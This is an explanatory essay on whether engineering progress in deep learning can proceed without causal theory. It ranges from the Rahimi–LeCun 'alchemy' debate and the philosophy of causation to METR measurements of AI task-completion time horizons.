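# Can engineering progress in deep learning do without scientific theory?

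## How neural networks are built and why researchers argue about theory

Deep learning is a way of making software by training it on data instead of writing rules. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many layers and up to billions of adjustable numbers. A computer then repeatedly changes those numbers to reduce the function's error. Engineers found most of the techniques by trying things and keeping what worked. Nobody has a general explanation of why the results are so good, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

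The disagreement intensified in December 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received an award there for a paper they had written ten years earlier, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, published a reply within days.

### The exchange between Rahimi and LeCun

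The following year, Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* reported Rahimi's complaint that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one network design over another. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, of the kind a physicist runs to isolate a cause, in place of "trying things until they work". Many people had heard the complaint as a demand for more mathematics. Rahimi and Recht wanted researchers to treat "because it worked" as a justification of last resort, but they did not want the field to slow down.

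LeCun thought the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that understanding is good but argued that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples were the lens and telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. His explanation was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complex one only when it has become practically important. If that is right, working neural networks will lead theorists to develop a theory of them.

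LeCun also argued that demanding theory can do harm. He wrote that the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would settle on a solution. Researchers turned instead to methods that came with proofs, which he compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. This seems the stronger of his two arguments because it gives a case in which insisting on theory held back the technology in dispute. His list of inventions shows the order of events but not what each theory added once it was developed.

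In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded a good deal, writing that alchemical approaches are important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. His concern was teaching, because experienced builders carry their knowledge as intuition, which newcomers cannot learn without simple experiments and theorems. The two men therefore disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Both wanted building to continue and saw value in understanding, but they differed over whether the field was neglecting explanation or whether explanation would follow eventually.

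### What training a network involves

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are too.

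Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. For a language model the loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. The standard procedure for reducing it is gradient descent, which repeats one line of arithmetic:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move.

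Even in a network with a single weight θ, whether training succeeds depends on the learning rate η. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)², which is smallest when θ equals 3 and has gradient 2(θ − 3). Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weight to 0.6, the second to 1.08, and later steps close in on 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6, the second lands at −1.32, and each later swing is wider than the last. Algebra shows that training converges here for any learning rate between 0 and 1 and fails above 1. In a real network, the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move, so nobody can calculate the best learning rate this way before training starts.

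A large network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising the examples, so engineers also measure its loss on test data held back from training. Users care about a network's generalisation, which is how well it performs on inputs it was not trained on.

Gradient descent sets the weights, but people have to choose the hyperparameters before training begins. These include the learning rate, the number of layers and the number of examples per step (the batch size). *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of networks trained on repeated data, lists four settings for weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), four for the cap on the size of the gradient, and four for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Trying every combination of just these three hyperparameters would take 64 training runs.

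### How engineers settle the decisions in one training run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, on eleven trillion tokens. The model was meant to fit on a phone, which ruled out much larger designs. The team based the overall layout on Llama, Meta's family of models. Most teams also start from somebody else's working design, so they benefit from thousands of earlier experiments, whether or not anyone has explained the results.

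From there the team proceeded mostly by ablation, which means changing one component, training a small model and comparing it with the unchanged version. A typical trial trained a model of about one billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight processors. The team ran more than a hundred ablations during the project. Intuition was a poor substitute for these tests. For example, adding scientific papers to the training data can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent training text.

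One of these decisions required both calculation and experiment. A language model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, consists of many parallel "heads", and each head stores numbers for every token it has read. Engineers can calculate how much memory this takes by multiplication. In one eight-billion-weight design reading 8,192 tokens, the stored numbers take up 4 gigabytes, and letting groups of heads share them divides this by the group size. The team had no calculation to predict how much sharing a model could stand before its performance suffered, so they trained the variants. They found that groups of up to eight heads roughly matched the unshared design, while groups of sixteen or more did significantly worse.

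Other decisions rest on measured regularities. Scaling laws, which are measured curves relating a network's error to its size, its data and the computation used, help a team divide a fixed budget between a larger network and more data to get the lowest loss. In a smaller example, basic gradient descent often follows nearly the same path if engineers double both the batch size and the learning rate and halve the number of steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this began as a rule of thumb, and that theorists later derived it from a mathematical model of training as a partly random process. Engineers can use the rule to adjust a good learning rate for a new batch size, but they have to find that first rate another way.

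Full derivations are rarer, and they tend to settle only part of a decision. The size of the initial random weights is a simple example. A unit in the network adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a random weight, and a sum of n such terms typically grows like the square root of n. Engineers must therefore shrink the initial weights by the same factor to stop signals from exploding as a network gets wider. This reasoning determines how the weights should change with width, but not what size to start from. In Hugging Face's comparison of published models, the seven-billion-weight versions of DeepSeek LLM and OLMo 2 start with typical weight sizes of 0.006 and 0.02, and both train successfully.

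Much the same holds for the learning rate. Simon and Kunin's paper describes theory that derives how the best learning rate should change as a network widens, so that engineers can tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one. Engineers still tune the small model by trial and error. For instance, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports a learning rate of 0.001, chosen through initial experiments on three small models.

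Trial and error takes a lot of computation. For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The physicist Adriano Barra, in Communications of the ACM's *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, calls trial and error grossly inefficient and expects that a theory of network design would save a lot of electricity. Small trials can also mislead. Hugging Face recounts how the Chinese company MiniMax tested a less computationally demanding form of attention that looked promising in small models, then found clear deficits in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. In its own work, Hugging Face has found that it can confidently rule out a change that hurts a small model, but that a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

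### Complexity, not secrecy

Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about how a neural network learns is hidden, although people often call these networks black boxes. A researcher with access to a network can record every weight, gradient and intermediate signal at every step, and knows the exact equation that produced them. Few sciences have this advantage, and biologists, for example, have to infer the rules that govern a cell. Companies keep many of their models private for commercial reasons, but their own engineers can inspect everything.

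Some groups have published all of this. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 complete snapshots from the training of its language models, along with the code and the order of the data, so anyone can regenerate the text used at any step or resume training from a snapshot. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses similar public snapshots, about twenty for each of nine models, to compare the order in which abilities appear.

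Neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex. Someone who read SmolLM3's weights aloud at one per second would need about 95 years, and would still have no explanation of how the model works. The effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, and small changes can have large effects. Rahimi and Recht gave examples in which changing only the order in which a computer adds the same numbers led gradient descent to a very different solution. Another of their examples of instability turned out to be a software bug, as they acknowledged. They also observed that the parts of a training setup have become adapted to one another. Engineers adjust a network's design until the usual training method works on it, and a method that reduces training error faster can then produce a network that does worse on test data. This makes it hard to tell what any one component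 contributes.

The complexity of neural networks does not rule out a theory of them. Simon and Kunin's group compare them to water in a pipe. The path of a turbulent fluid is hard to calculate, but we can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from a single number, computed from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. A theory of deep learning might likewise predict a few important quantities without predicting the individual weights.

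Such a theory would still not explain everything a particular network does. Hutson distinguishes Rahimi's alchemy problem, which is to explain why the field's methods produce good systems, from the more familiar black-box problem, which is to explain how one trained system arrived at its output. A researcher could make progress on either without solving the other.

### The question in dispute

Researchers on both sides accept that iteration works. Rahimi praised the people who are good at it, and Simon and Kunin, who argue for theory, concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. The dispute is about whether theory-free iteration can replace causal theory, and about which purposes iteration can serve on its own and for how long. Theory-free iteration means building, measuring and keeping what works, without an account of why it works. A causal theory explains the mechanism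 behind an effect and predicts what would happen under changes not yet tried.

The purpose matters because trials answer some questions much better than others. A trial shows directly whether a change lowered a model's error on a familiar task, but engineers have no trials to show how the model will behave in conditions that nobody has tested or that would be too dangerous to test. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, also interviewed by Communications of the ACM, thinks the field has some theories of design but no theory of how a system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world.

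LeCun wrote that criticising the field for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later worked out the theory of heat engines. The comparison assumes that a theory of deep learning will come. Someone can accept it and believe that deep learning will eventually need a causal theory, or can go further and hold that practice will never need one. Evidence that a technology flourished before its theory supports the first view. It supports the second only if it also shows that the technology could have made the same later progress had the theory never arrived.

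## Rules of thumb, empirical laws and causal theories

Whether engineers can do without a theory depends on what it would add to what they learn from trials. Their knowledge comes in three main kinds: rules of thumb, empirical laws and causal theories. These differ most clearly in how useful they remain when conditions change.

A rule of thumb is a practice people keep because it has worked, without stating why or when it works. An empirical law is a measured relationship between quantities that people can use to make predictions without knowing its cause. Only a causal theory also covers changes nobody has tried, because it gives the mechanism.

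A gardener may water tomatoes every second day because that has always worked, but the habit is no guide to watering in a drier climate. A more careful gardener might measure many plants and fit a formula for how their height depends on water and fertiliser. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) discusses a formula of this kind, which can predict the effect of a little more water but fails if most of the season's water is poured on the last day, even though the total is the same. A theory of the plant's physiology should still hold where the formula fails.

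Knowledge can also move from one kind to another. For example, raising the learning rate along with the batch size was a rule of thumb until theorists derived the relationship between the two.

### Seeing a low barometer and setting one

The philosopher of science James Woodward makes this test more exact. On his account of causal explanation, a relation is causal if it still holds when someone intervenes on the supposed cause. The relation between a barometer reading and a storm fails the test. Low air pressure lowers the reading and also brings the storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it.

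Suppose a town has storms on 10 per cent of days, but on 60 per cent of days with a low barometer reading. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 60 per cent, but should leave it at 10 per cent if they pushed the needle down by hand. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two cases with a "do" operator, writing P(storm | low reading) = 0.6 for the first and P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.1 for the second.

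The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions for a manipulation to count as an intervention. The manipulation must take complete control of the supposed cause. It must affect the outcome only through that cause, which fails to hold when patients recover because they expect a pill to work. It must not depend on anything that affects the outcome separately, so an experimenter testing whether barometer readings cause storms can't set the needle according to the air pressure. And it must not change the outcome's other causes.

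Critics call this circular, because moving a needle is already causing something. The Encyclopedia's entry accepts that the account cannot define causation in non-causal terms. But an experimenter can still learn about causes by experiment, because knowing that a hand moved the needle doesn't require knowing whether the needle affects the weather.

Hitchcock and Woodward treat stability under intervention as a matter of degree, which makes the distinction between empirical laws and causal theories less sharp. The gardener's formula contains no mechanism, but it holds under some interventions, whereas the barometer rule holds under none. Scaling laws are similar to the formula, since engineers choose the size of each network and then measure its error. A law tested in this way is more than a correlation, but engineers can't tell from it where it will stop holding.

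### Kepler's law and the mass it left out

Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which he published in 1619, is an empirical law that a causal theory later absorbed. Let T be the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and let a be its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. Then

T² = a³

Mars is at 1.524 on this scale. The cube of that is 3.54, whose square root is 1.88, and Mars does take 1.88 years to orbit the Sun. Saturn, at 9.54, should take 29.5 years, which is also correct.

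Now apply the same formula to Io, a moon of Jupiter, which orbits Jupiter at 0.00282 of the Earth's distance from the Sun. The formula gives an orbit of 79 minutes, but Io takes 42.5 hours. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, explains the discrepancy. Leaving out the small mass of the orbiting body, Newton's version is

T² = a³ / M

where M is the mass of the body at the centre, with the Sun's mass as 1. For planets M is 1, and the formula reduces to Kepler's. For Io we can turn the formula round and solve for M, which comes to about 0.00095. Jupiter therefore has roughly a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Europa, another moon on a wider and slower orbit, gives the same figure.

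Someone without Newton's theory could still have noticed that Jupiter's moons follow Kepler's pattern with a different constant. But they would have had to measure a new constant for every planet with moons, and would have had no reason to connect it with mass.

Newton's theory also connects orbits with falling objects, because the same mass is responsible for both. If g is the acceleration of a dropped object at the Earth's surface (9.81 metres per second, per second) and R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres), a satellite at distance a from the Earth's centre takes

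T = 2π √(a³ / gR²)

For a satellite 400 kilometres up, this gives an orbital period of about 92 minutes. An engineer could have calculated that in 1950, years before anyone launched a satellite, from the Earth's size and the acceleration of a dropped weight. The International Space Station orbits at about that height and takes close to 92 minutes.

Hitchcock and Woodward find the same pattern in Galileo's law of falling bodies, which relates the distance an object falls to the time it takes. The law holds near the Earth's surface but fails on Mars. Newton's theory covers both because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables. They suggest that perhaps the most fundamental way to make an explanation deeper is to add a variable that a simpler law treated as fixed.

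This matters for theory-free iteration because more data of the same kind would not have revealed the role of the central mass. Every planet Kepler studied orbits the Sun, so that mass never varied. For bodies orbiting the Sun, his law needed only tiny corrections from theory. The example also offers some reassurance to people who would wait for theory, because Newton had Kepler's law to work from.

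### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians have had their own version of this argument. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided them into two cultures by how they treat the process that produced their data. Members of the data modelling culture assume a form for that process, such as a straight-line relation with random noise, then estimate the unknown numbers and read the result as information about nature. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture, to which deep learning belongs, treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the data modelling culture, and thought their commitment to it had produced irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

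Breiman had come to this view as a consultant. One project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, was to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments it breaks into, to tell whether the compound contained chlorine. Standard statistical methods were hard to adapt to the data. Breiman's team had 30,000 known compounds and kept 5,000 for testing. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 95 per cent accuracy. But the 1,500 questions available to the tree came from research into the traces that chlorine leaves in a spectrum, so even this predictive success drew on some knowledge of causes.

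Breiman's main criticism of data models was that conclusions drawn from them are about the model's mechanism, which may not be nature's. The usual checks are weak: he once simulated data in which the output depended nonlinearly on seven input variables, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Two statisticians can therefore fit different models to the same data, find that both models pass every check, and reach different conclusions about how nature works.

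In a comment published with Breiman's paper, Bradley Efron wrote that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He accepted that prediction alone is occasionally enough, as when the post office wants a machine to read handwritten addresses. But he argued that most statistical surveys aim to identify causes, and that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes".

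Efron later conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me", because prediction algorithms had come to dominate attention in the field (quoted in Boaz Barak, *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*). His concession was about which methods would flourish, not whether they explain anything. In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), he called the algorithms a powerful addition that still needed substantial development before scientists could use them routinely.

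David Cox's objection is more directly about changes in conditions. In *Comment*, he accepted that a purely empirical method may be best when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, and gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples. He then asked what would happen to the number of cancer cases in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10 per cent. Existing data are only indirectly relevant to such a question, and Cox thought that without some understanding of the underlying process, the answer becomes more and more tentative. Breiman's success with chlorine does not answer this objection, because his test compounds came at random from the same collection as the training compounds.

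Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures* (2021), objected that Breiman had mistaken one part of science for the whole, and had held statistical models to an unattainable standard by expecting them to represent well-established mechanisms. The objection is fair to working statisticians, who often use a model as a convenient summary, but it does not support the stronger claim that a good fit establishes the cause.

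### Why accurate prediction does not establish a cause

Two accounts can agree on every observation and disagree about what an intervention would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a pair of equation systems with this property. Here is a version with simple numbers and no random error. In both accounts, a tomato plant grows two units of leaf for each unit of fertiliser. They differ over the fruit:

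Account A: fruit = fertiliser + 3 × leaf

Account B: fruit = 7 × fertiliser

With one unit of fertiliser, the plant has two units of leaf, and both accounts predict seven units of fruit. They also agree for any other amount of fertiliser, so a gardener who varies only the fertiliser cannot tell which is right. If the gardener strips off the leaves, account A predicts that the fruit will fall from seven units to one, and account B predicts no change.

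In a related criticism of Breiman, Judea Pearl argued in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that a predictive model describes how the analyst gets from inputs to a forecast, not how nature produces the outcome, and so cannot guide interventions. For example, Efron's 2020 paper describes a study of 102 men, half with prostate cancer, that measured the activity of 6,033 genes. An algorithm trained on half the men correctly classified 50 of the other 51. Barak points out that such a model is well suited to predicting who is ill but may be of little help in choosing a few genes to investigate in the laboratory.

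Methods that search data for causes do not remove the difficulty. In *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard methods assume the data include every common cause of the measured variables, which is rarely true in practice. Researchers who study neural networks are better placed than most because they can set any weight or internal signal to a chosen value and run the network again, but they still have to decide which of the billions of possible interventions are worth trying.

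### Cases that do not fit neatly

A false theory can yield a useful tool. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions and added adjustable circles until the predictions were excellent. Copernicus's first Sun-centred model was less accurate, as Barak notes, so an astronomer choosing by accuracy alone would have kept Ptolemy's. But Copernicus's simpler model was the one that Kepler could refine and Newton could then explain. Accuracy was a poor guide to which model would lead to a theory, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

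Medicine has similar cases. William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were lower in districts higher above the Thames. His law fitted the figures well, although he wrongly attributed the pattern to bad air. Cox mentions biological research in which false hypotheses about the underlying process led to important progress. A tool's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory its inventor believed.

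A true theory can also be too coarse to use. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that a theory of plant growth might predict the height of one crop less accurately than the gardener's fitted formula. They cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that physics has the same problem. Physicists measure the decay rates of unstable isotopes directly, and deriving such results from fundamental equations requires approximations that often reduce accuracy. The theory of initial weights in a neural network likewise doesn't give engineers a starting value. An engineer who needs one number for a familiar design should usually use the measured value.

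An empirical law that holds across a huge range is the hardest case for the threefold division, because it can seem as secure as a theory. The microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that this regularity explains anything, however widely it holds. It depends on the exact conditions of the early universe, and it does not show what would have happened if those conditions had been different.

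An empirical law can fit decades of data and still fail when people base policy on it. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a curve, based on nearly a century of British data, in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that governments could accept some inflation in return for more jobs. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from a theory of how people form expectations that this trade-off would disappear once workers came to expect the inflation. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

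### What makes a theory deep

A causal theory is deep when a few principles cover many cases. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, points out that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, then a description of the smallest parts is always best. By that standard, the deepest explanation of a neural network would be the complete record of its weights and the arithmetic that changed them. Researchers already have that record and still lack an explanation, so a deep theory must have few principles as well as wide coverage.

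A law that covers more cases does not necessarily explain more. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to a law about gases. The combined law applies to more things, but it adds nothing to our understanding of why an object took three seconds to fall. Newton's theory does add to that understanding, because it shows what Galileo's law depends on.

Some people who argue about the risks of advanced AI have also claimed that deep knowledge is mainly useful for ruling things out. Someone who understands the conservation of energy can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without studying its gears. They argue that someone with a deep understanding of goal-directed planning could similarly see that a whole class of safety proposals must fail, without being able to forecast how AI will develop. Someone with only shallow knowledge, by contrast, extends a trend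 or an analogy without asking what produces it.

Sceptics ask how anyone but its proponents could check a theory of advanced AI. Physicists trust the conservation of energy because it has passed a great many tests, and no theory of advanced AI has a comparable record. Defenders reply that people can have good reason to believe a theory because it explains known facts, as natural selection did in the nineteenth century. That is true, but people can easily fit a story to known facts, and someone who finds an explanation natural is a poor judge of whether it is right. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case until defenders name an observation that would count against their theory.

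One failed prediction need not refute a deep theory, because some hidden factor may be to blame. That defence is reasonable if somebody then looks for the factor. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

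## The case for waiting and seeing

A causal theory of deep learning could be valuable without being worth much effort today. Someone who advises waiting can accept that Newton's theory did things Kepler's law could not. They only need to believe that neural networks will keep improving without a theory, that the delay will do little harm, and that a theory will be easier to find later.

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

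1. Technologies have usually come before the theories that explain them.
2. Deep learning improves fast by iteration and shows no sign of stopping.
3. Theory has contributed little to that improvement.
4. Trials are cheap, and when one fails, engineers can see the failure and recover from it.
5. Any theory that engineers turn out to need will be cheaper to find later.

The conclusion is that effort should go to iteration now.

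A made-up example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose developing a theory would take 100 units of effort today and 40 in five years. Waiting saves 60 units, so it is the better choice unless the wasted trials, missed improvements and accidents from five years without the theory would outweigh that saving. Premise 5 implies that the saving is large, and premises 2 to 4 imply that the losses from delay are small. Premise 1 adds that engineers in other fields seem to have built things before they had a theory, without regretting it.

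The example also exposes a gap in the argument, because something has to make the theory easier to develop. If it gets easier because a few researchers keep working on the problem, most people can wait, but not everyone can.

### Who holds which premise

"Wait-and-see" is a label for the combined argument, and each writer discussed here holds only part of it. LeCun holds the first premise and comes close to the fifth when he predicts that theorists will take up neural networks because the networks have become important.

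Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, states the third premise bluntly, writing that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". He counts several simple tricks among the field's biggest breakthroughs, including the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that gradients pass through the network more easily. He expects a similar approach to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

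Yet Aschenbrenner does not advocate waiting. AI companies planned to extend their current alignment methods as far as they could, then use smarter AI systems to help with the remaining research. That plan relies on something like premise 5. Aschenbrenner thought it might work but called it "underwhelmingly unambitious", and wanted billion-dollar projects on the hard problems straight away. He also thought alignment would need more conceptual work than making models capable would.

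In the KDnuggets article *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism*, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, tried to explain why theory had helped so little. Mathematical guarantees usually show that an algorithm will come close to the best model of a certain kind, which is little use if all models of that kind are poor. A spell-checker may be guaranteed to catch certain misspellings, but a human editor is more helpful even without a guarantee. Many guarantees also cover a worst case that may never occur in real data, or depend on false assumptions about the data.

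Lipton saw that the record was mixed. In 2015 he suggested that the three most valuable algorithms in machine learning were much simpler methods with well-understood theory, such as fitting a straight line to data. That claim would be harder to defend now.

Lipton also supports part of premise 4, since he credits large datasets and parallel computers with letting researchers test many ideas at once. A typical trial for SmolLM3 used about a thousandth of the computation of the main training run, although the trials together used a substantial amount. One critic of Aschenbrenner's essay accepts that failures are visible and recoverable when researchers are trying to make a model more capable, but not when they are trying to make a very powerful one safe.

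### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the essay people most often cite for trusting iteration. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into a system. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the system. His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving, while a method built on human knowledge improves only as fast as people can add to that knowledge.

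His main example is chess. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs for the board game Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In a US government speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computing beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

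This history is good evidence against writing chess knowledge into a chess program, but much weaker evidence against a theory of deep learning, which would be about training rather than chess or speech. For example, the theory that lets engineers carry a learning rate over from a small network to a large one helps them use more computation, as Sutton recommends. He wants researchers to build in only general methods of discovery, but leaves open whether they could improve those methods by understanding them.

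One part of the essay does count against some kinds of theory. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If trained networks are as complex, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer their internal computations, will be very hard. A theory of the training process could still be simple, just as gradient descent is simple even though it produces complex weights.

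Sutton also chose his examples to illustrate his lesson, and even they include some exceptions to it. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Convolution builds in the human knowledge that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of an image as in the right.

### How shared tests drive progress

Even with cheaper computation, engineers need a way to choose between designs. In 2024 the statistician David Donoho attributed the field's speed in making that choice to three practices: researchers share their data, share code that anyone can run, and compete on public benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with agreed scores. He called the combination "frictionless reproducibility" and thought it explained the recent speed of progress better than any special property of AI.

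In practice, a team downloads the best published system, changes something and measures the score on test data. If the score rises, the team publishes the new code and other teams build on it. Nobody has to explain why the change helped. In 2012, for example, researchers entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the best rival. Researchers who had doubted neural networks could see that this one did better without accepting any theory about them.

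Some safety researchers who favour experiment over theory similarly argue that precise scores reveal small improvements, which add up over many papers, whereas human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They also point out that ImageNet was useful because systems that did well on it tended to do well on other vision tasks.

This seems to explain fast iteration better than Sutton's account alone. It also implies that the process needs a score that researchers can get quickly and that rises when the system gets better at what people want. Without such a score, engineers can still try changes, but they have trouble telling which ones to keep.

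### METR's measurements of the pace

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Most benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR instead looks at the longest tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools such as a way to run code, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that has this form:

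p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

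From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every six or seven months, reaching roughly an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises yearly growth from a little more than threefold to tenfold.

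AI systems may be causing part of this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the estimate is right, iteration is getting faster partly because the models it produces help to run the trials.

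### How far the trend can be trusted

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but an error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

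The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so it seems sensible to read "3.6 months" as about three or four months.

Confidence intervals for single models can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too cautious. November's figure of 27 hours is quite close to the January prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

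Equal multiples of task length also differ in how hard they are to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent doublings more impressive, because they came after the easier increases.

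A steady trend doesn't show how long it will last. METR has compared different curves and found no evidence of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. The time-horizon trend is an empirical law, like Kepler's, without a known mechanism that would let us predict where it stops. The absence of a slowdown so far is therefore only a modest reason for confidence about the next ten years.

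### Where progress is slower

METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which makes them well suited to iteration. Other work can look very different. One of the main developers of the time-horizon method reported in January (METR, 2026) that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It suggested that companies can train models especially well on these subjects because a computer can check the answers.

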